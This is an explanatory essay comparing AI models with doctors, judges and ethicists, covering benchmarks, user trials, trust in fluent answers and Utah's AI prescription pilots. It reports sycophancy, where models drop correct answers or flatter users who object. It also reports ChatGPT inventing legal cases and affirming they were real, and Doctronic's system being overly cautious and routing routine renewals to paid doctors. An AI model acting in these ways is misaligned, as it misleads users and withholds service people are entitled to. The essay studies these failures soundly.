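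Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models matched or beat students on several collections but did worse than senior residents and attendings. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, notes that models score much higher on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

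The models chose "much more likely" and "much less likely" too often, and they often treated a new fact as relevant when it made no difference. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning were especially prone to extreme answers. One of them, o1-preview, scored only 58.2%, although it beat doctors at diagnosing difficult written cases in the experiments by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues. Diagnosing a completed case seems to be a different skill from deciding how much one more symptom should matter.

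But the script concordance test can't show that the doctors revise their opinions correctly. The clinicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues greatly overestimated how much a positive test result should raise the chance of disease, and they agreed with one another. If a script concordance panel made the same mistake, a model that used the right numbers would lose marks. The attendings who outscored the models have much the same training as the panel, so they would share its good and bad habits.

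Questions based on tidy teaching cases may also differ from real work. *ER-Reason* (2025) uses notes from real emergency patients instead. Two attending physicians independently annotated each step of the diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. This produces a single answer for scoring but discards the disagreement that script concordance tests were designed to keep.

### A model among the judges

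Courts officially handle disagreement by having a higher court decide. This makes it possible to say what the precedents require, but not whether a good judge would always follow them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Different versions described the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it.

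OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had done the same in the original research. The judges did the reverse, and the defendant's character influenced their decisions more than precedent did. Posner and Saran tried asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. (Claude wrote the summary, and the two researchers lightly edited it.)

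Posner and Saran think the judges did better. In a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport, they argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They add that the model decided much as the students did, so it is a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse than judges overall and still better at ignoring a defendant's charm. The judges may also have had a bias that experience had not corrected. Favouring likeable defendants hurts unlikeable ones with the same legal case. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions of the appeal, which is too few to measure either effect precisely.

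Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, describes a third way of deciding. When the law compels a result she dislikes, she follows it, but may state her disagreement in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. A test that records only who won the appeal can't distinguish her decision from one that applies the law mechanically.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a later experiment in which human judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner suspects that this consistency may be a weakness too. Models learn law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else influenced the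 judge. He may be right about what the opinions omit, but that includes prejudice and tiredness.

Models can also disagree sharply with each other even when each gives consistent answers. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment in which five models advised on whether a company should break a contract if it would make more money by doing so and could fully compensate the other side for its loss. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A business owner who consulted only one of these two models would get consistent, confident advice and no hint that the other usually gives the opposite advice.

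### Moral advice

Ethics has experts, in the sense of people who have studied the arguments for years, but they have reached no consensus on many practical dilemmas. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

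The result shows that the public likes the model's advice at least as much as a distinguished philosopher's. Popularity is a fair test of a newspaper column, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice was better. Good moral advice sometimes tells people they have behaved badly, and readers may prefer a reply that spares everyone's feelings.

Doctors have professional guidance on moral questions such as when to respect a patient's refusal of treatment. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three models with a panel of physicians on 44 such cases. The physicians agreed substantially with one another (kappa of 0.77), as did the models (0.73). But the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 for Gemini to 0.32 for ChatGPT.

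Each group might have taken the agreement among its members as a sign that it was right, but on many cases at least one group must have been wrong. The researchers then adjusted the models to fit the physicians' consensus, and agreement rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. So a model can learn a panel's moral views, but it would presumably have learned the opposite views just as readily from a panel that held them.

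### Scoring answers without a reference standard

Panel agreement gives only loose limits on how accurate a source is. Take a set of yes-or-no questions on which the panel is right with frequency p, and a source that matches the panel with frequency m. The source is right when it agrees with a correct panel or disagrees with a wrong one, so its accuracy must lie between

|m + p − 1| and 1 − |m − p|

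Suppose an expert panel is right 80% of the time and a model matches it 90% of the time. The model's accuracy is 70% if it disagrees with the panel only when the panel is right, and 90% if it disagrees only when the panel is wrong. A second model that matches the panel 60% of the time could be anywhere from 40% to 80% accurate, so it might be more accurate than the first.

Researchers can reduce these limitations by examining the disagreements, as the oncologist did with the St. Gallen questions and senior doctors did with 20 of the Johannesburg hospital cases. It helps if the reviewer doesn't know which answer came from the panel. Even then, agreement with a panel works best as a measure of how well a source reports expert opinion, which is enough if the source is only needed to report that opinion.

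In a blind preference test, judges cannot favour a famous name or mark down a machine, but they can reward only qualities they can recognise. The law professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues' could have spotted most errors of law, while members of the public comparing answers about contract law would mainly be judging how clear and convincing each answer was. Preferences are also more informative when judges give reasons, since "it missed the main statute" and "it was friendlier" support very different conclusions.

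Later outcomes are the best evidence on questions that time will settle. Researchers could store models' and specialists' answers to this year's disputed questions about breast cancer, and score both when results from the next large trials come out. They could do the same for some economic predictions, which later data will confirm or contradict. The drawback is that companies will have replaced the models by the time the results arrive.

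Advice is harder to score than prediction because each person can try only one option, as with treatments. The usual solution is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether each person gets advice from a model or an expert, and researchers compare the average results for each group. Such a trial could show that one source's patients live longer, but the researchers must first decide what counts as a good result. If one group lives slightly longer and the other has far fewer side effects, they can't tell from those measurements alone which advice was better.

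Outcomes may never show whether moral advice was right. A woman who follows a columnist's advice and tells her friend an unwelcome truth will find out whether the friendship survives, but she won't learn from this whether she was right to tell him.

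## Do ordinary users get the answers that models can give?

Most of the comparisons so far gave the model a complete written case and scored its reply. Someone with a headache at home has to write the case herself, without knowing which details matter, and then interpret the answer. If, for example, she supplies the necessary facts 70% of the time and acts on a correct answer half of the time, even a model that never makes a mistake would help her in only 35% of cases.

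### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost this way. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could come up at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

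The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups, and each person played the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups each consulted a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered.

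Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the participants' conversations for the conditions each model had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
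| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition. Most of the conditions were common, so the control group may have recognised some without help.

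### Where the answers got lost

About a quarter of the accuracy was lost before the model had named a relevant condition. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which invited narrow answers.

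The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss came afterwards. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but at most about half of those correct suggestions reached the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

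Participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. A real patient would care more about the answer, but would also be frightened and wouldn't have a written description of the symptoms. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, since it favours long lists and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average.

Developers can't easily find this problem without recruiting people to test the model. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient instead, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions predicted this no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

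### Have newer models closed the gap?

The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the newer models. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (30 November 2026), Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning still cited the trial as the largest user study of medical advice from chatbots.

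The closest study to a repetition of Bean's is in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Some could choose among models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the web. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and on three of four tests they outscored experts who had used the web. This is a large improvement on Bean's result, where people with a model did no better than those without one. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

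These novices were not typical users, either. There were only 57, some had tested models before, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. In a real laboratory, novices gained much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that participants who used models more did not perform better, and suggests that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

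Some training in the subject seems to help a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those who could use a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. Unlike most of Bean's participants, the students knew which findings mattered and could judge whether a suggested disease fitted them.

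Newer models handle long conversations better. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical exchanges, human graders passed 60% of GPT-5's answers and 32% of GPT-4o's. But the way a patient describes a problem still affects the advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on the same cases in several formats that differed in the wording of the case and the form of the reply. Overall accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. On four clear emergencies, though, 17% to 50% of replies, depending on the format, recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

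The gap may well have narrowed since 2024, especially for people with time and some background knowledge. But it remained for the biology novices, and no newer measurement exists for ordinary patients.

### Why political questions went better

A British study found that talking to a model increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the web. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 voters after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. They then asked 1,147 people to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Before and after the research,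 everyone rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements.

Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users also finished sooner, in 18 minutes on average instead of 20. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 0.05 between the groups as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but its 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the study can't rule out a modest advantage for either method. (The effect of doing the research at all was 0.26.)

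This result is closer to Bean's than it looks. In both studies, people with a model did about as well as people with a search engine, except that in Bean's study those with a model were worse at naming conditions. Luettgau and colleagues didn't report how well the models would have scored alone, so their participants may also have missed much of what the models could have told them.

The political task was also easier to put into words. A user who types "immigration statistics" has given the model most of what it needs, because the facts about immigration are the same whoever asks. A diagnosis depends on facts that only the patient has, such as whether the headache came on within seconds. The political participants also only had to recognise true statements, while Bean's participants had to name a condition themselves.

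### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

In the medical trial, participants discarded many correct suggestions. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that people can also accept incorrect ones, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in NEJM AI. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, along with doctors' replies, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

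The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for the model's accurate answers and 50% for its inaccurate ones, which is about what random guessing would produce. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

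In the second experiment, people judged the answers without knowing where they came from.

| Answer | Judged valid | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

The inaccurate answers scored at least as well as the doctors' answers, and people were about equally willing to follow all three kinds. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted the model's accurate answers more when those answers were labelled as coming from a doctor.

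The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had rated only "maybe" accurate. The doctors had typed short replies on a website, some of them full of errors and hard to follow, so we can't infer much from the ratings about how patients would judge a doctor in person. None of the participants were ill, either. The study is better evidence that people can't spot a weak answer than that they prefer models to doctors.

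### Misleading signs of competence

Shekar's participants found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate. Clear writing usually suggests that a person knows the subject, but a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that users overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

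Many models also display their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the display invites people to defer to the model because it looks like careful thought, even though the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. They don't test this claim with an experiment.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did run an experiment. They showed 125 people, 25 in each of five groups, a model's answers to hard science and maths problems that few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and people earned a bonus for judging correctly which ones. The study's published scores imply these acceptance rates:

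| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures only partly support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion somewhat better. Only showing arguments both for and against made people noticeably less likely to accept a wrong answer, and that difference could be due to chance, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. None of the explanations helped much, as the best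 groups judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A user's agreement with an answer may be the most misleading sign that the model is reliable. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when its reasoning contained a mistake. So a model that tells users what they already believe will seem reliable to them.

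### What happens when the user objects?

When a patient doubts an answer, a good adviser checks it and changes it only if it was wrong. Some models do much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two small open models and found that when a user objected, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only about 13% of the time. If such a model got 70 out of 100 questions right and the user objected to every answer, it would lose about 29 right answers and gain about 4, ending with about 45.

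Models differ widely in how often they abandon a claim when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by challenging their answers on subjects such as health, law and history. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. On average the models kept their claim unchanged 65% of the time, but they apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies. More than half of the apologies came with an unchanged claim, so a user can't tell from the tone whether the model has changed its answer. The researchers didn't score whether the claims were correct, so the models may sometimes have been wrong to keep them.

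The form of the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had 11 frontier models judge whether the actions in 240 short stories were wrong. They continued each conversation both with and without an objection from the user, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict when the user objected.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly doubts the answer |
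|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 points | +5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26 points | +4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 points | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 points | +15 points |

Claude Opus 5 did not yield to either kind of objection. A user who tests a model with one kind of objection may therefore get the wrong impression of how it responds to another. The models yielded most on questions where their answers had varied from one attempt to the next. On the ten stories that Claude Sonnet 5 found most evenly balanced, a contrary opinion raised its rate of changing sides by 92 points. A second opinion would be most useful on such questions, but the model mostly repeated the user's opinion.

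Changing an answer can also be the right response. When Huang and Zhang repeated the test with arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any new working.

People can sway a model without meaning to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the model far more likely to change its recommendation, usually to something less urgent. A worried patient who adds that her husband thinks it's nothing may only be reporting his opinion, but the model can treat it as evidence about her symptoms.

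Agreeable models don't always do harm. In a second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed, and these users learned as much about politics as people who used an ordinary GPT-4o. The users with the agreeable model may have been looking for facts more than approval.

### What a consultation adds

A doctor asks about facts that a patient may not think to mention. If a patient asks whether her headache could be due to stress, the doctor will ask how suddenly it started and whether her neck is stiff. Much of diagnosis depends on this questioning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

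Models can also question users, since questioning needs only words. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot trained to ask about a user's circumstances. In a blinded comparison, 130 people with health questions of their own rated it more helpful than the ordinary Gemini model it was based on. The study measured people's preferences and did not test whether they ended up better informed. Physicians supervised the conversations that AMIE, the Google system, had with patients at a Boston clinic. They corrected or added to as many as six of the 98, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

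Professionals may still be better interviewers. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a set of simulated psychiatric consultations, experienced clinicians scored 4.25 for interviewing quality, while the best of 12 models scored 3.72. For expressed empathy, the best model scored 2.16 and the clinicians 1.22. Patients are unlikely to notice when an adviser fails to ask a question, though they can easily notice when one sounds kind.

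The doctor can then check the patient's account by examining her. A patient who says her stomach hurts "all over" may wince when the doctor presses on the lower right side, which points to appendicitis. A chatbot can ask her to press there herself and describe what she feels, but she has never felt a normal abdomen for comparison.

A doctor can also follow up by ordering a test, reading the result and seeing the patient again if she doesn't improve. Many early symptoms fit several diseases, and the cause often becomes clear after a few days. An ordinary chatbot conversation ends when the user stops typing, so a user whose symptoms change has to notice, realise the change matters and go back to report it.

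Information also gets lost in consultations with doctors, because patients forget things and doctors fail to ask. But a doctor's record with real patients already reflects those losses. For example, the 11.1% of dangerous diseases that clinicians miss includes cases in which the patient never mentioned the crucial symptom. A model tested on a complete written case has all the information it needs, so comparing its score with the doctor's record favors the model. A fair comparison would need a group that consulted a doctor, which Bean's trial didn't have.

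## Does accountability make an expert more trustworthy?

A doctor who gives dangerous advice can be sued and even lose her licence. A language model has no savings or career to lose, and many people trust the doctor more for this reason. They may think accountability makes her more likely to be right, which researchers can test. Or they may think it is better to depend on someone who has to answer for her mistakes, even if she makes as many as the model does.

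Accountability could improve reliability by keeping incompetent people out of a profession, giving its members a reason to be careful, and correcting those who make mistakes. Medicine relies on licensing, malpractice law and complaints to do this.

### Licensing

A licensing exam is useful only if people who do well in it also do well at work. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues checked this in a 2007 study of more than 3,000 doctors who had taken a Canadian clinical skills exam in the 1990s. They reported that doctors with low scores for communicating with patients later attracted more complaints, so the exam measured something that mattered in practice. The study couldn't show how much harm licensing prevents, because the people it keeps out never see patients.

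A model's counterpart to licensing is testing before release. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases and then release that same version, whereas a 60-year-old surgeon may have passed her exams thirty years ago. But models lack an independent examiner with the power to fail them. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorised any AI chatbots by July 2026. The physician Eric Bressman told him that the situation resembles American medicine in the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards.

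Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, supported its application to the state with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that this helped Utah officials decide to go ahead. But the company's own scientists wrote the study, which tested the system on new complaints, not on renewing long-term prescriptions.

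### Liability

Few injuries caused by medical negligence lead to a malpractice claim, which may weaken the law's power to deter negligence by making it expensive. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) compared malpractice claims in New York with the records of more than 30,000 hospital patients. Physicians read the records and judged which patients had been injured through negligence. The study found that only 1.53% of those injuries led to a claim.

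Across the whole state, the researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and counted 3,570 claims, or about one claim for every eight injuries. Nearly all of the negligent injuries led to no claim, because most of the claims in the sample concerned patients who, in the reviewers' judgement, had not suffered a negligent injury. The records date from 1984, and patients today may be more or less likely to sue.

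Most studies have found no association between the risk of malpractice liability and the quality of care, according to *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a review by Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020). Of 12 studies that used measures such as patient safety and satisfaction, 7 found no association and 5 found one in some of their analyses.

An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review pooled subtle legal changes with other kinds of liability pressure, which may have hidden a real effect. It adds that doctors often don't understand the law or respond to actual differences in their risk. That may explain why studies find so little effect, but it also undermines the case for liability, since liability can't do much to guide doctors who misjudge their risk.

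The standard of care the law requires may matter more than the severity of its penalties. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* compares US states that define negligence differently, and finds signs that treatment improved when states raised the standard they expected, but no evidence that it got worse when they lowered it. Fear of lawsuits may also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests and treatments, which protects the doctor, sometimes at the patient's expense. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, describe this practice, known as defensive medicine, as one possible cause of rising US health costs. Most of this research compares higher and lower levels of liability, so it doesn't show how doctors would behave with none.

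Liability could work better on AI companies than on doctors because each company serves far more people. If 1.53% of negligently injured patients make a claim, a doctor who injures two patients a year this way can expect one claim about every 33 years. At the same rate, a company whose model injured 10,000 people a year would face about 153 claims annually, enough for its lawyers to notice a pattern quickly.

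That assumes injured users can sue. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine article described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A private arbitrator would decide each dispute instead of a court. If all 153 people had to bring separate cases for capped damages, many would not bother.

### Complaints and corrections

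Malpractice records could help regulators decide which doctors to investigate. Studdert (2019) found that about 2% of US doctors accounted for 39% of the claims that ended in a payment between 2003 and 2015. Doctors with several such claims were more likely than others to stop practising, but also more likely to move to smaller practices, where fewer colleagues might notice a mistake.

An AI company can correct every copy of its system at once, while persuading thousands of doctors to change a prescribing habit can take years. After doctors raised safety concerns, Utah removed several medicines, including a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of those Doctronic's system could renew.

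But someone has to notice the error first. Utah requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient who spends a year on the wrong dose may blame her tiredness on age. A doctor who sees her every six months is more likely to notice the mistake. Correcting a model's answer to one question may also change its answers to others, so a company that fixes one error should repeat its earlier tests.

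### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive some rules so that a company can test an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used one to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. In the autumn, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The system can choose only from preapproved treatment plans and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In both pilots, doctors supervise less closely with each stage.

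| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Doctors approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines | A doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients |
| Second | Doctors review the next 1,000 soon after the system has issued them | A doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the event, for 500 patients |
| Third | Doctors check a random sample | A doctor checks a weekly sample |

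Senior doctors give trainees more independence in much the same way. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, suggests a "digital residency" as one possible way to license AI systems. If doctors found no dangerous decisions among the first 1,250 for a group of medicines, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of such decisions was below about 0.24%.

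The early results are mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no harm to patients. By the end of September, it had received 2,317 requests, of which the AI had completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians reviewing the results for the state have flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they would make up more than 2% of the requests it completed.

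The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still checking every renewal. It also reminded the members that their role was advisory. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking only for himself, told Perrone that the system can renew blood thinners, which may become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

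The pilot relaxes professional discipline too. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed system renew prescriptions. It makes a similar promise to any Doctronic clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the label might reasonably assume that the doctor checked the prescription and could lose her licence for carelessness.

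In another respect the state has more control over Doctronic than over a doctor, because it can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah's sandbox agreements can also include fines and payments to users. But Utah can't waive federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and so might need the FDA's permission.

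### Who pays for the mistake?

Even if accountability did nothing to prevent errors, it could help the people who suffer from them. Suppose a doctor's advice causes serious harm with probability d, a model's does so with probability m, and a patient harmed by the doctor has a chance c of full compensation, while one harmed by the model gets nothing. The patient's expected uncompensated loss is lower with the doctor if

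d × (1 − c) < m

If half of injured patients were compensated in full, the doctor could cause almost twice as much harm as the model and still be the better choice financially. If 1.53% were compensated, the share of negligent injuries that led to a claim in New York, she could cause only about 1.6% more. The real share of harm compensated may be lower because some claims fail, or higher because people with the worst injuries are probably more likely to sue. Compensation is in principle a good reason to prefer an accountable adviser, but it is a weak one when so few injured patients receive it.

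People harmed by bad advice can be compensated even when the adviser isn't a person, as long as somebody pays. New Zealand compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment without asking them to prove negligence, and a country could do the same for injuries caused by AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

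Liability for medical advice is less settled. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked it out, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. A patient knows whom to blame when a doctor renews the wrong medicine. But according to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, responsibility for a mistake by Doctronic might fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms.

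Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and its agreement with Utah preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies. That right may be difficult to use, because the company's terms deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim normally requires. Utah has also excused the system from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need it as evidence.

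Responsibility is much clearer when a professional passes on a model's mistake. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge punished them largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

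These fines give lawyers a strong reason to check a model's citations, which benefits clients even if their lawyer knows less law than the model. But a fine can deter only lawyers who know that a model may invent cases, and people who represent themselves have no lawyer to check for them.

### Loyalty and conflicts of interest

A source can give accurate advice and still harm the person it advises if their conversation isn't kept private. A chatbot might give good advice about a sexually transmitted infection, and the company that runs it might then sell the conversation to an advertiser. Doctors and lawyers have a duty to keep such conversations confidential. Courts generally can't force a lawyer to reveal what a client told her to get legal advice, but US law gives no such general protection to conversations with a chatbot.

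Such duties can bind a company as well as a person. Utah's agreement forbids Doctronic from selling users' data or using it for advertising, even with the names removed. A state could apply the same rule to every company that gives medical advice.

Professionals also have a duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, but they don't always do so. Many US doctors earn more if they do more procedures, and drug companies pay some doctors for speaking and consulting. Patients can at least look up many of these payments, because US law requires the companies to report them to a public database.

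AI companies make money from subscriptions and, increasingly, from advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said the ads would not influence its answers. Users can't easily check this, especially since a company can change a model's answers without telling anyone.

Doctronic shows how hard it can be to spot a conflict. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been overly cautious, often passing uncontroversial requests to a doctor. Caution is reassuring in a new medical system. But those doctors work for Doctronic's own telehealth service, which normally charges $39 a visit, compared with $4 for an automated renewal. If patients in the pilot pay the usual fee, the company earns more when its system declines to decide. (A clinic that charges for an appointment before it will renew a prescription has the same conflict.)

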